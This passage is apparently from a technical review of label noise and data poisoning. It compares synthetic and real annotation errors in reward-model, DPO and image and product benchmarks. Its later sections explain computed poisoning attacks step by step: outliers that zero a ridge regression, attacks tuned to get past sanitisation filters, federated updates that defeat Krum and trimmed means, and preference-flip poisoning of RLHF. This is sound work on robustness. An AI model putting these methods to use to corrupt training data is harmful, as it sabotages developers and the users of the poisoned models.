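where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The ideal margin is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If 90% of people prefer A, it is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Swapping 10% of the labels lowers the recorded preference for A to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the ideal margin to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. The margin has shrunk by 31%, but A still wins, so accuracy is unchanged. With unlimited data, this would remain true at any swap rate below 50%.

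By the same formula, the ideal margin for this pair halves at a swap rate of 19%, and for every pair it halves at 25% or below. Gemma's estimated halving point is higher, at 32.6%. The estimate could be off, since Wu had no measurements between 30% and 50%. If it is right, Gemma's scores must have been too confident for the corrupted labels or too cautious for the original ones. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but a late halving point can also mean that a model's scores don't reflect how unreliable its labels are. The two models also differ in architecture and learning rate, so size is only one possible explanation.

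A smaller margin is not always harmful. Developers typically train a language model against a reward model by maximising the expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If corruption only halved every score, halving β would restore the same trade-off. The level of corruption that halves the margin is therefore not the level at which a reward model has lost half its value.

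Accuracy has the opposite weakness of making the damage look small. The clean DeBERTa model beat guessing by only about 17 points, so the 4.5 points it lost at 30% swaps were about a quarter of its advantage. Accuracy also hides changes that offset each other. At 10% swaps, the corrupted model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean one. Since net accuracy fell by just 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs, even without corruption.

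Wu also tested how well the reward models select responses. For each of 200 prompts, he generated up to 64 responses, took the one that a corrupted reward model scored highest, and scored it with the clean reward model. The benefit of this selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, although each corrupted model's own score for the selected response kept rising with the number of responses. This test measures agreement with the clean model, which inherits any errors in the original labels, but it is closer to what a developer cares about than the margin or the accuracy.

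The choice of which pairs to swap also matters. At a fixed rate of 30%, Wu compared swapping "easy" pairs, those with the largest margins, with swapping "hard" pairs, those with the smallest. Swapping hard pairs almost eliminated the signal in both architectures, while swapping easy pairs left most of it intact. For DeBERTa, 40% of test pairs changed order after hard swaps, 23% after easy swaps, 20% after random swaps at the same rate, and 44% after random swaps of half the data. This is surprising because reversing a clear preference contradicts the model more strongly than reversing a close call. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close calls, but he did not test this separately. A result for 30% random swaps is therefore a poor guide to the effect of swapping 30% chosen by a rule. A later section covers swaps chosen by an attacker.

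### Testing a defence on its own kind of noise

A rule-based generator can also make a defence look good by matching its assumptions. Transition matrices are the simplest case. Li and Zhu describe a family of methods that estimate the transition matrix T, use it to convert the model's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the recorded label, and compare that with the label in the data. If the experimenter generated the errors from a transition matrix, the method's central assumption is true by construction. Such a test can show that the estimation works, but not what happens when errors depend on the example.

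The problem is harder to see in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which studies preference flips that depend on the pair. Its generator computes six numbers for each pair: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and implied rewards. A logistic model, which squeezes a weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, turns these into a flip score. The generator flips every pair that scores at least 0.8 and leaves the rest alone, with the weights adjusted so that the desired share of pairs crosses the threshold.

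Their defence, FA-DPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, ordinary DPO minimises −log p. FA-DPO minimises

−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)],

where ε_x is its estimate of the probability that this particular pair is flipped. When ε_x is 0, this is ordinary DPO. When it is 0.5, the expression no longer depends on p and the pair has no effect. Above 0.5, the pair counts as evidence for the opposite preference. FA-DPO estimates ε_x with a logistic model of the same kinds of features as the generator uses.

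Xu and colleagues recognised this risk and let the defence use only the length features in these tests, to imitate the mismatch it would face in practice. This makes the test less circular, but the generator and the defence still overlap considerably, since both are logistic models that take length as an input. The log-probability feature, as Xu and colleagues define it, covers a whole response and so tends to fall with every added word, which makes much of it predictable from length.

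The results on HH_Golden, a dataset in which chosen and rejected responses differ in obvious ways, suggest how much this helps. The table gives test accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter model. For comparison, the second column gives the accuracy of a model that ranks every pair correctly except the flipped ones, which it has learned as labeled.

| Pairs flipped | Flips learned as truth | Ordinary DPO | FA-DPO |
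|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

Ordinary DPO stays close to the second column, as it would if it had learned the flipping rule along with the real preferences. Random flips would not have this effect on a dataset with such clear preferences, because they leave no rule to learn. FA-DPO stays near 99% because it can also learn the rule and undo the flips. Xu and colleagues report that FA-DPO's estimates of ε_x clearly separate flipped pairs from unflipped ones.

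On UltraFeedback, a second preference dataset, FA-DPO's accuracy rose with corruption, from 67.2% at 10% flips to 71.0% at 30%. More flips give the defence more examples of the corruption rule, although more corruption should not help a learner. The measured harm also depends on the metric. Ordinary DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 68.2% without flips to 51.9% at 40%, barely better than guessing, but its win rate only fell from 67.0% to 64.4%. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which another language model prefers the trained model's responses to those of the model before preference training.

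The tests without added flips avoid the circularity, since any errors in the original datasets came from elsewhere. In these tests, FA-DPO used all its features and beat the best competitor's accuracy by 2.3 points on UltraFeedback and 0.4 on HH_Golden, with almost no difference in win rate. With 40% simulated flips, it led in accuracy by 16.7 and 36.8 points. The small gains do not show that the defence fails on real errors, because the original data may contain fewer errors to correct. But the large gains appeared only on flips that the researchers generated with a model much like the one inside the defence. A more demanding test would flip pairs by a rule that no weighted sum of length can approximate, such as one based on the topic of the prompt.

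Tests described as "adversarial" can have the same problem. In *CURATRON*, Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024) rank responses from a matrix of pairwise preferences. Their method splits the matrix into a simple underlying pattern and scattered large errors, and they prove that it works wherever an adversary places those errors, provided there are few enough. In their main simulation, however, they choose the corrupted entries and the size and direction of each error independently at random, so the errors are scattered as the method assumes.

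In the standard preference model, the theorem applies only when fewer than n/1,024 comparisons per response are corrupted, where n is the number of responses. The simulation has 500 responses, so the limit is below one and the theorem allows no corruption. In one series of runs, about 100 of each response's comparisons were corrupted. The method ranked responses better than three ordinary methods, but the errors at that level were all random, so neither the theorem nor the simulation shows how it handles other kinds of corruption at that level.

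### What random flips can stand for

Random flips are a fair model of carelessness. An annotator who stops reading and clicks at random on a share p of the items produces symmetric noise of the including kind, in which the random label can be the correct one. With preference pairs, half of the random clicks will be correct, so Wu's 16.3% of swapped labels corresponds to annotators who click at random on about a third of the pairs. Class-dependent noise suits annotators who pay attention but confuse similar categories, and instance-dependent noise suits those who struggle with difficult examples. The next section covers how closely these models match the mistakes people make.

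Experiments with random label corruption are much weaker evidence about people who coordinate. Suppose a dataset has 10,100 training examples in 100 groups of 101 near-identical ones. There are two possible labels, all examples in a group start with the same one, and the learner gives every group its majority label. If the experimenter flips 30% of all labels at random, the chance that the majority in a given group is wrong is about 1 in 77,000, so the learner almost certainly gets all 100 groups right. An attacker who wants one particular group misclassified can always succeed by flipping 51 labels in that group, which is about 0.5% of the data.

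## How synthetic corruption compares with real errors

To test whether synthetic errors are a fair substitute for real ones, researchers need a dataset with both people's mistakes and the correct answers. They can then train the same methods on the real mistakes and on synthetic ones added at the same rate.

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built what they describe as the first dataset of real label errors with an adjustable error rate. They started from two image collections, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of objects and animals) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car), and searched Google Images for more pictures of each class. Annotators made about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 pictures and found about 67,000 that did not match their class. The researchers used these to replace up to 80% of the original training images in each class. The "ladybug" class, for example,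 might gain a picture of a fly. For comparison, they also made synthetic versions by changing the same shares of the original labels to classes chosen uniformly at random.

Web errors usually did less harm than symmetric ones. Averaged over ten error rates from 0% to 80%, an ordinary network trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet reached 64.9% accuracy with web errors and 58.3% with symmetric ones. On Stanford Cars the figures were 77.7% and 53.8%. The exception was a network trained first on a large clean dataset and then on Mini-ImageNet, which did slightly worse with web errors (81.6% against 82.3%). All these figures are peak accuracies, the highest reached at any point in training. By the end of training, web errors did less harm to this network too.

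Robust methods helped less with web errors. In training from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, MentorNet, which in this version ignores training examples with a high loss, beat ordinary training by 3.5 points with symmetric errors but by only 0.2 with web errors. Jiang and colleagues' own method, MentorMix, gained 12.6 points with symmetric errors and 2.1 with web errors.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, since web errors did less damage and left less to repair. But on Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix gained 3.4 points with no web errors and only 1.4 when 80% of the images were wrong. There, it seems to have improved training in general, with no sign that it repaired the errors. For pretrained networks on Stanford Cars, however, its advantage grew from 2.2 points to 8.1 as errors increased.

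Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong pictures resemble the right ones. Another possible reason is that many of the wrong pictures show things outside the dataset's classes. Mini-ImageNet has no class for flies, so a fly labelled "ladybug" teaches the network nothing false about the other tested classes. A symmetric flip gives an image of one tested class the label of another, so it always teaches the network something false about the class the image came from.

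### Human labels for the same images

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports a comparison in which real errors did more harm than synthetic ones. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes, creating CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. About 18% of a single worker's labels were wrong, compared with 9% of labels chosen by majority vote. The researchers also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong. Workers really made these mistakes, but the rate is high because the researchers selected for them. On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image, 40% of labels were wrong without any such selection.

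They then counted how often workers mistook each class for every other class and generated synthetic labels from the resulting transition matrix. The human and synthetic labels therefore had the same error rate and the same confusions between classes, and differed only in which images were mislabeled.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 92.9% accuracy with clean labels, 86.7% with 40% synthetic errors and 77.7% with 40% human errors. The drop in accuracy more than doubled when the errors fell on images that people find confusing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with human labels than with synthetic ones.

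The researchers also tested directly whether human errors depend on the image. They sorted each class's images into five groups of similar images and compared how workers mislabelled each group. Across each dataset as a whole, the mislabelling differed between groups far more than chance would explain. For about half of the CIFAR-100 classes, however, they found no significant difference, so a transition matrix may describe the mistakes in those classes adequately.

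These results do not contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, because the two studies compared different kinds of errors. Jiang and colleagues compared symmetric noise with web pictures that often belonged to none of the classes. The CIFAR workers could only choose among the dataset's own classes, and the synthetic labels copied the workers' confusions. Whether real errors are worse than synthetic ones depends on the kinds of each being compared.

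Some of the labels counted as human errors may be correct. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish" but which the workers tended to label "man". In CIFAR-10, all three workers chose the same label, different from the official one, for about 240 images. Either those images are very misleading, or some of the presumed-clean labels are wrong.

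### Products in the wrong category

Real errors also did more harm than synthetic ones in product data from the Polish online marketplace Allegro. For *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 74,094 of these products (15%) in the wrong category, and the errors were later corrected by staff or after customer complaints. The rest were popular products that staff had already checked.

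The researchers then produced four synthetic versions with the same error rate. One used symmetric noise. Another moved products to the next category on the list, and a third moved them between neighbouring categories, such as summer and winter tyres. The most realistic version took its transition matrix from the mistakes of a trained classifier. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training and of three robust methods. GJSD uses a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels, ELR discourages a network from abandoning its early predictions, and SPL discards the 15% of examples with the highest loss in each batch.

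| Errors in the training data | Ordinary training | GJSD | ELR | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Symmetric | 72.0% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Next category | 71.9% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
| Neighbouring category | 71.8% | 71.4% | 73.1% | 67.6% |
| Classifier's mistakes | 70.8% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| Sellers' mistakes | 63.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% |

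The sellers' mistakes lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by 11.1 points, while the most harmful synthetic errors lowered it by 4.1. Rączkowska and colleagues tried nine robust methods. Among these, GJSD recovered almost half of the loss from symmetric noise, and ELR recovered about 30% or more of the loss from each of the three class-dependent kinds. None of the nine recovered more than 0.02 points of the loss from sellers' mistakes.

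One reason is that the sellers' mistakes are concentrated. Sellers often list safety shoes as ankle boots or derby shoes, and all-season tyres as summer tyres. In many categories, more than half of the products that belong there carry another label, even though the overall error rate is only 15%. Transition-matrix experiments usually exclude this case by keeping the true label the most common label in every class.

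The sellers' mistakes also have a pattern that a network can learn. Rączkowska and colleagues measured how often a model repeated the wrong label on mislabelled products that it had not seen in training. This almost never happened with symmetric noise, and it happened 2% to 8% of the time with the two most realistic synthetic kinds and up to 70% of the time with sellers' mistakes. Mislabelled products make up about 15% of the data. A model that repeats the seller's mistake on 70% of them is therefore wrong on about 10% of all products, which is close to the whole loss in accuracy.

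The way the researchers collected the data probably widens the gap. The mislabelled products came from complaints and clean-ups, while the correctly labelled ones were popular items. With the sellers' labels, a model is never trained on correctly labelled examples of the products from complaints and clean-ups, but it is tested on similar ones. The synthetic errors fall on both groups, so most of the products from complaints and clean-ups keep their correct labels.

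### Why plausible errors are hard to filter out

Many robust methods, including DivideMix, treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. The loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Suppose that, for a photograph of an all-season tyre, a network gives "all-season tyre" a probability of 0.6, "summer tyre" 0.35, and each of 98 other categories about 0.0005. If a random flip has changed the label to "toothbrush", the loss is about 7.6, which makes the error easy to detect. If a seller has labelled it "summer tyre", the loss is only 1.05. A correctly labelled but unusual tyre, to whose label the network gives a probability of 0.3, has a loss of 1.20. A filter that discards the examples with the highest losses would therefore remove this correct example before the one the seller mislabelled.

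Such a filter therefore keeps examples with plausible but wrong labels and discards difficult examples that the network needs. Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that discarding difficult examples is especially harmful in their data, where many categories have few products and a discarded example may be hard to replace.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in *NoisywikiHow*. Their dataset has 89,143 instructions from wikiHow, such as "check calories on food packaging", and the task is to match each one to one of 158 goals, such as losing weight. They describe the errors in the dataset as real-world noise, but they injected the errors themselves. They chose the instructions that most closely resembled ones in other categories, replaced each with its close match, and kept the old label. This imitates human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases according to psychological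 research.

With 40% symmetric noise, the losses of correct and incorrect examples were well separated after four rounds of training, but with 40% plausible errors they overlapped closely. Co-teaching relies on this separation because it trains two networks that each pick low-loss examples for the other to learn from. Averaged over error rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, it improved on ordinary training by 1.2 points with symmetric noise but was 0.2 points worse with plausible errors. SEAL, which corrects labels individually instead of discarding examples, gained between 2.3 and 3.0 points with plausible errors at every rate.

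The same mechanism may explain why DivideMix and Co-teaching failed on some of Islam and colleagues' datasets, where the wrong label is often a class that a damaged copy of the example resembles.

Stopping training early also helps less with plausible errors. Networks are slow to memorise random mistakes, so accuracy on clean data rises before it falls, and a developer can stop near the peak. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on Stanford Cars with 40% symmetric errors, accuracy peaked at 69.3% and ended at 56.8%. With 40% web errors, it peaked at 82.2% and ended at 81.4%, so stopping at the peak would have gained less than a percentage point.

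### Does the ranking of methods change?

A synthetic test could give the wrong accuracy for every method and still identify the best one. To check how well synthetic tests rank methods, the table uses published accuracies to give the rank correlation between results on synthetic errors and results on real errors (or, for *NoisywikiHow*, plausible ones). The correlation is 1 if the methods come in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary training counts as one of the methods.

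| Data and synthetic noise | Methods | Rank correlation | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images, symmetric (four set-ups) | 7 or 8 | 0.67 to 0.85 | In three of four |
| CIFAR-10, 9%, matched matrix | 18 | 0.38 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 40%, matched matrix | 18 | 0.00 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, 40%, matched matrix | 18 | 0.92 | Yes |
| *NoisywikiHow*, 10% to 60%, symmetric | 7 | 0.18 to 0.71 | Yes |
| *AlleNoise*, 15%, symmetric | 10 | 0.38 | No |
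| *AlleNoise*, 15%, classifier's mistakes | 10 | 0.65 | Nearly tied |

Tests with synthetic noise usually identified the best method when one was clearly ahead. DivideMix came first on all three CIFAR comparisons in the table, and SEAL came first at every error rate in *NoisywikiHow*. The ranking of the other methods was much less reliable. Some of the changes in rank are trivial because many methods had almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% synthetic errors, third to tenth place were within half a point of one another.

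Other changes in rank are too large to dismiss, including those of SPL and MentorNet, which both filter examples by loss. In *AlleNoise*, SPL came third out of ten with symmetric noise and last with the sellers' mistakes. It also came last with noise based on a classifier's mistakes, which suggests that more realistic synthetic noise can give some warning of such drops. In the web-image study, MentorNet fell from second to fifth of seven with a network trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, and from second to sixth of eight with a pretrained network on Stanford Cars.

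On CIFAR-10, however, a filter of this kind compared better with ordinary training on human errors than on synthetic ones. Co-teaching reached 85.7% accuracy with 40% synthetic errors, one point below ordinary training, and 83.8% with 40% human errors, six points above it. Its accuracy was lower with human errors, as expected from the argument about plausible labels, but it lost only 1.9 points while ordinary training lost 9.0. Seven of the 17 robust methods tested beat ordinary training on synthetic labels, compared with 16 on human labels, so the synthetic test alone could suggest that most of these methods don't help.

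The order hardly changed on CIFAR-100, although its error rate was also 40%. One likely reason is that its 100 classes are narrow, so an image's class is a good guide to how people will mislabel it. A transition matrix then captures more of the real pattern, which would also explain why the human and synthetic labels led to such similar accuracies.

The largest reversal comes from medicine. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, published in December 2025, compares ten robust methods and ordinary training on seven datasets. With symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ (a variant of Co-teaching) and DivideMix had the highest average accuracy, at 64.6% and 63.2%, against 48.8% for ordinary training. With real errors they came last, at 39.3% and 38.8%, while ordinary training came third at 49.7%. The rank correlation between the two conditions is −0.58. The benchmark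 also generates instance-dependent noise, using wrong labels that a classifier scores highly. The ranking under this noise is somewhat closer to the ranking under real errors, but still a poor guide to it, with a correlation of −0.27.

The type of error may not have caused the reversal, because the benchmark uses different images for each type. The synthetic errors are in pictures of tissue, skin, blood cells and organs, and the real ones are in retinal photographs and chest X-rays. A method might do badly on the real errors because some diagnoses are rare in those datasets, or because the images are harder to classify. The researchers identify class imbalance as a problem for methods that select examples. To separate these explanations, someone would have to add synthetic errors to a verified version of the retinal and chest images, as the CIFAR study did with its photographs.

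### Damage to test images

The best evidence in favour of synthetic corruption comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers train models on ordinary images and then damage the test images. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models that assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. It reports a strong correlation between the models' average performance on images with real changes in weather and lighting and their average performance on images with simulated ones.

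An earlier paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), found more mixed results. Performance on synthetic corruptions does not always predict performance on real changes in the data, and how well it does so depends on how many kinds of corruption a benchmark includes and how well it balances them. The two papers are compatible, since simulated fog may be a good guide to real fog but not, for example, to photographs taken from unusual angles.

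Neither result applies directly to false training data. Fog in a test image hides information from a model that has already finished learning, whereas a wrong training label changes what the model learns and can affect its answers on every later image that looks similar. Fog also obscures an image in much the same way regardless of the model, so a simulation mainly has to get the optics right. An experimenter simulating labelling mistakes has to predict which examples people will find confusing and how they will label them.

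A correlation across models may also reflect general quality, since a better model tends to do better under any conditions. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with errors in the training data. For seven pretrained network designs, they compared accuracy on the standard ImageNet test with accuracy after further training on data with web errors. The correlations were 0.91 for Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 for Stanford Cars, and they saw a similar relationship with symmetric errors. Synthetic errors may therefore be good enough for choosing between a weak network and a strong one. They are less dependable for choosing between two robust methods on the same network, because general quality differs less there and the outcome depends more on how each method handles the errors.

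### Mistakes made without an opponent

None of these comparisons tests a method against someone who wants it to fail. The annotators and sellers would have made the same mistakes whichever method the researchers later used. An attacker who learned that a developer filters out examples with a high loss could choose wrong labels with a low loss, and switch to other errors if the developer changed the filter.

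For CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the researchers also rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, such as choosing the same class every time. These were some of the people who came closest to being hostile. Allegro's records show that a seller put a product in the wrong category, but not why. Some sellers may have done it on purpose to attract more buyers, and we can't tell them apart from those who were confused.

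Real mistakes can show whether a method copes with plausible errors, which random flips cannot. They are weak evidence of how much damage someone could do by deliberately choosing the same number of wrong labels. On Allegro, the average category has 88 products, and no seller was trying to find the category where a few dozen wrong labels would do the most damage.

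## Attacks computed to damage the learner

A saboteur who wants to do as much harm as possible with a few dozen wrong labels has an optimisation problem to solve. Let D be the clean training data, with n points. The attacker looks for a set of bad points B that maximises

L(ŵ), where ŵ is the model that results from training on D and B together

and L is the model's error on new examples. B may contain at most εn points, and each of them has to look ordinary enough to get past the defender's checks.

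This is hard to solve exactly, because measuring the harm done by any candidate B requires retraining the model. The attacks in this section therefore use shortcuts. Most fix a harmful outcome in advance and work backwards to the data that would produce it.

### A regression that predicts zero

Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked their own method, Sever, in this way. Their first test used ridge regression, which predicts a response y as w·x and chooses the weights w to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. They wanted outliers that would drive w to zero, so that the model would predict 0 for every input. If the rows of X are the clean inputs and y holds the clean responses, each outlier is

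X_bad = yᵀX / (α·n_bad), y_bad = −β,

where n_bad is the number of outliers, and α and β are two numbers that the attacker can tune.

The gradient of the loss at w = 0 shows why this works. A point with loss ½(w·x − y)² contributes (w·x − y)x to the gradient, which is −yx when w = 0. The clean points therefore add up to −yᵀX. Each outlier contributes β·yᵀX/(α·n_bad), so all of them together contribute (β/α)yᵀX. The penalty contributes nothing, because its gradient is proportional to w. The total is

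(β/α − 1) yᵀX,

which vanishes when α = β. Ridge regression has only one minimum, so training ends at w = 0.

For example, the three clean points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on a line through the origin with slope 2, and yᵀX is 2 + 8 + 18 = 28. With α = β = 7, a single outlier at (4, −7) brings the fitted slope to exactly 0. With α = β = 4, the outlier is at (7, −4) and has the same effect. The attacker can thus make the response less unusual by making the input more unusual, or the reverse, depending on which one the defender checks.

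With so few points, either outlier is easy to see, but outliers are much harder to spot in high dimensions. One of the researchers' synthetic datasets has 5,000 training points with 500 features, each drawn from a standard bell curve. A clean point lies about 22 units from the centre, because 500 small deviations add up. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and the attacker adds 500 outliers with α = β = 1. Each outlier is about 10.5 units from the centre, and its response of −1 is unremarkable. Its loss under the ruined model is ½, the same as the average clean point's. A filter that discards distant points or points with a high loss will mostly discard clean ones.

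Sever can detect the outliers because they all pull in the same direction. Clean points outnumber outliers ten to one, so each outlier has to pull ten times as hard along that direction as the average clean point pulls against it. Sever finds the direction in which the pulls vary most and scores each point by its squared pull along that direction. In this example, the outliers score about 110 and the clean points about 3 on average.

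By the same arithmetic, the attack needs a minimum number of outliers. With 100 instead of 500, each must pull five times as hard. The attacker could place them 22 units out, like the clean points, but would then have to give each a response of about −2.3. Only about one clean point in 50 has a response that large in either direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the attack needed roughly 2% outliers on the synthetic data used in this example and roughly 5% on real data.

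The researchers trained on 3,084 of 4,084 real drug-discovery records, each with 410 features. They tuned α and β separately and added a little random noise to each outlier, which increased the damage. They compared Sever with ordinary training and five other defences, including filters based on distance, loss and gradient size. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 for training on the original data. Most of the other defences did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded mainly good points. The researchers also tuned α and β to hurt Sever as much as possible, and report that its error stayed fairly small.

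### A different worst case for each method

The second test was spam detection with a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin between two classes. The data were Enron emails, 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing, and the error without an attack was 3%. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated the outliers with an existing poisoning algorithm, trying 96 settings.

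No single attack setting defeated all the alternatives to Sever, so testing every method against just one would have made at least one of the weaker filters look good. The researchers instead compared each method's worst error across the settings. With 1% outliers (41 emails), Sever's worst error was 7.34%, while those of the alternatives ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%.

At 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Its error stayed at or below 7% in 42 of the 48 attacks examined and was much higher in the other six. Training points that a support vector machine already classifies correctly by a wide enough margin have no effect on the fit, so they get a score of zero. Some outliers scored zero for this reason as long as other outliers were present. Once Sever removed the first batch, the boundary moved, and the hidden outliers began to increase the error. They also became easy to detect,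 but Sever was set to stop after two rounds. When the six attacks were rerun with a third round, the error was at most 7.4% in all of them.

### Choices that affect the result

That third round gave the defender the last move, because the researchers changed the defence after seeing which attacks beat it and then tested the new version on those same attacks. An attacker who knew about the third round might be able to hide outliers in one more layer. The result shows that the researchers had correctly diagnosed the six failures, but it is weaker evidence about attacks in general than the first set of runs.

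Sever also received information that a real defender would lack. In the regression tests, it removed a fraction ε/2 of the points in each of four rounds, or roughly twice as many points as the attacker had added. In the spam tests, the researchers set the fraction so that Sever could remove every outlier even if all of them were in the smaller class. Both rules use the true ε. The researchers also tuned the strength of the regularisation penalty on the uncorrupted data. The other filters had the same advantages, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but all the error rates are probably lower than a defender should expect. The researchers favoured one competitor, RANSAC, which fits many random subsets of the data, by reporting whichever fit had the lowest error.

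The experiments also don't closely match the theory. Sever's theorem covers a version that removes points at random according to their scores and stops when the remaining pulls are no longer too spread out. The experiments instead use a version that removes a fixed share of points in each of a fixed number of rounds. The attacks they test don't delete any points, although the theorem allows deletions and these can make an attack considerably stronger.

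The researchers suspect that the original drug-discovery data contain natural outliers. If so, a properly cleaned dataset would give an error below 1.23, and measuring damage from 1.23 makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

### Adapting to the filter

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The algorithm behind the spam attacks came from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, whose 2018 work was an early demonstration of adaptive attacks. They studied data sanitisation, which removes suspicious points before training. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit them with showing how to get past several common filters.

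The basic method treats the filter as one more constraint in the optimisation problem. If the defender discards every point more than a certain distance from the average of its class, the attacker searches only among points within that distance. A filter based on loss discards points that the model fits badly, but harmful points can pass it because the defender computes the losses with a model that has already trained on them. If the harmful points are consistent with one another, they can shift the model until it fits them well and fits some of the clean data badly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that such points often have a lower loss than the real data, and the Sever experiments confirmed this.

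A filter's success against clumsy outliers is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows its rule. The evidence for Sever is limited for the same reason. In the spam tests, "the worst attack on Sever" means the most harmful of 96 settings of an algorithm that predates Sever and was built to beat other filters. Choosing among settings adapts the attack a little, but the search did not use Sever's method of scoring points. An attacker who did use it might spread the outliers' pull over many directions, so that no single direction stands out, or deliberately arrange the outliers in more layers than Sever has rounds. The outliers in the six successful attacks were layered this way, apparently by accident. Sever's theorem limits what such attacks could achieve on data that meet its conditions, but the experiments do not test that limit.

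### Harmful updates in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a client can compute a harmful update directly instead of corrupting the training data. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of such attacks on aggregation rules meant to withstand malicious clients. Its experiments usually simulated 100 clients, 20 of them controlled by the attacker.

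In every round, the attacker works out whether each parameter of the shared model would rise or fall without an attack, then tries to push it as far as possible the other way. The method depends on the rule the server uses to combine the clients' values. The trimmed mean handles each parameter separately, discarding the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. Suppose the attacker controls 20 of 100 clients, the server discards 20 values at each end, and a parameter is about to fall. The attacker's clients all send values slightly above the highest honest one. The server discards these along with the 20 lowest honest values, so it averages the upper 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, this shifts the average by about 0.42 standard deviations. Sending enormous values would have the same effect but be easier to notice. Fang and colleagues show that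 no other choice of values pushes the parameter further in that round.

Krum, a second rule, selects the one client model that is closest to its neighbours. The attacker creates a model that has moved in the wrong direction and has the other 19 compromised clients send near-copies of it, so that it appears to have close neighbours. To find how far the model can move and still be selected, the attacker starts from a proven upper bound on that distance and halves the distance until Krum selects the model.

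Fang and colleagues tested one attacker who knew every client's model and another who saw only the 20 compromised clients and used the models those clients had trained honestly to estimate the rest. For comparison, they also tested random updates drawn from the same range as honest ones, and label flipping on the compromised clients. The table shows the error rates for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter across clients.

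| Rule | No attack | Random updates | Label flips | Computed, partial knowledge | Computed, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Krum is by far the weakest of the three under the computed attacks, although someone who tested only label flips might conclude that it is immune and that the median is the weakest. The attack on Krum is almost as damaging with partial knowledge as with full knowledge, so keeping the honest clients' data secret would not have helped much.

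Computed updates do more damage than label flips partly because the attacker sets the update itself, while a label flipper can only change data. An attacker who sends random updates has the same access, but those updates imitate honest ones and so could hardly do much harm. The gap in damage also varies between datasets. On a small breast-cancer dataset, label flips raised Krum's error from 3% to 14%, and the computed attacks raised it to 17%.

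The trimmed mean and the median both have proven limits on error, and these attacks did not refute the theorems behind them. The limits describe how the error shrinks as clients and data increase, but they omit constant factors, so they can hold even while an actual model's error quadruples. An attack that seems to break a guarantee may therefore show only that the guarantee was too loose to be useful at that scale.

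Fang and colleagues gave the server an advantage by telling it exactly how many clients were compromised. The attacker had a larger advantage because it controlled 20% of the clients. A later section discusses how realistic that share is.

### Choosing which preferences to flip

The effects of random swaps in preference data partly cancel out, but an attacker would choose swaps whose effects add up. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows how to choose such swaps for DPO when the model is log-linear, meaning that it scores each response by applying trainable weights to a fixed list of features.

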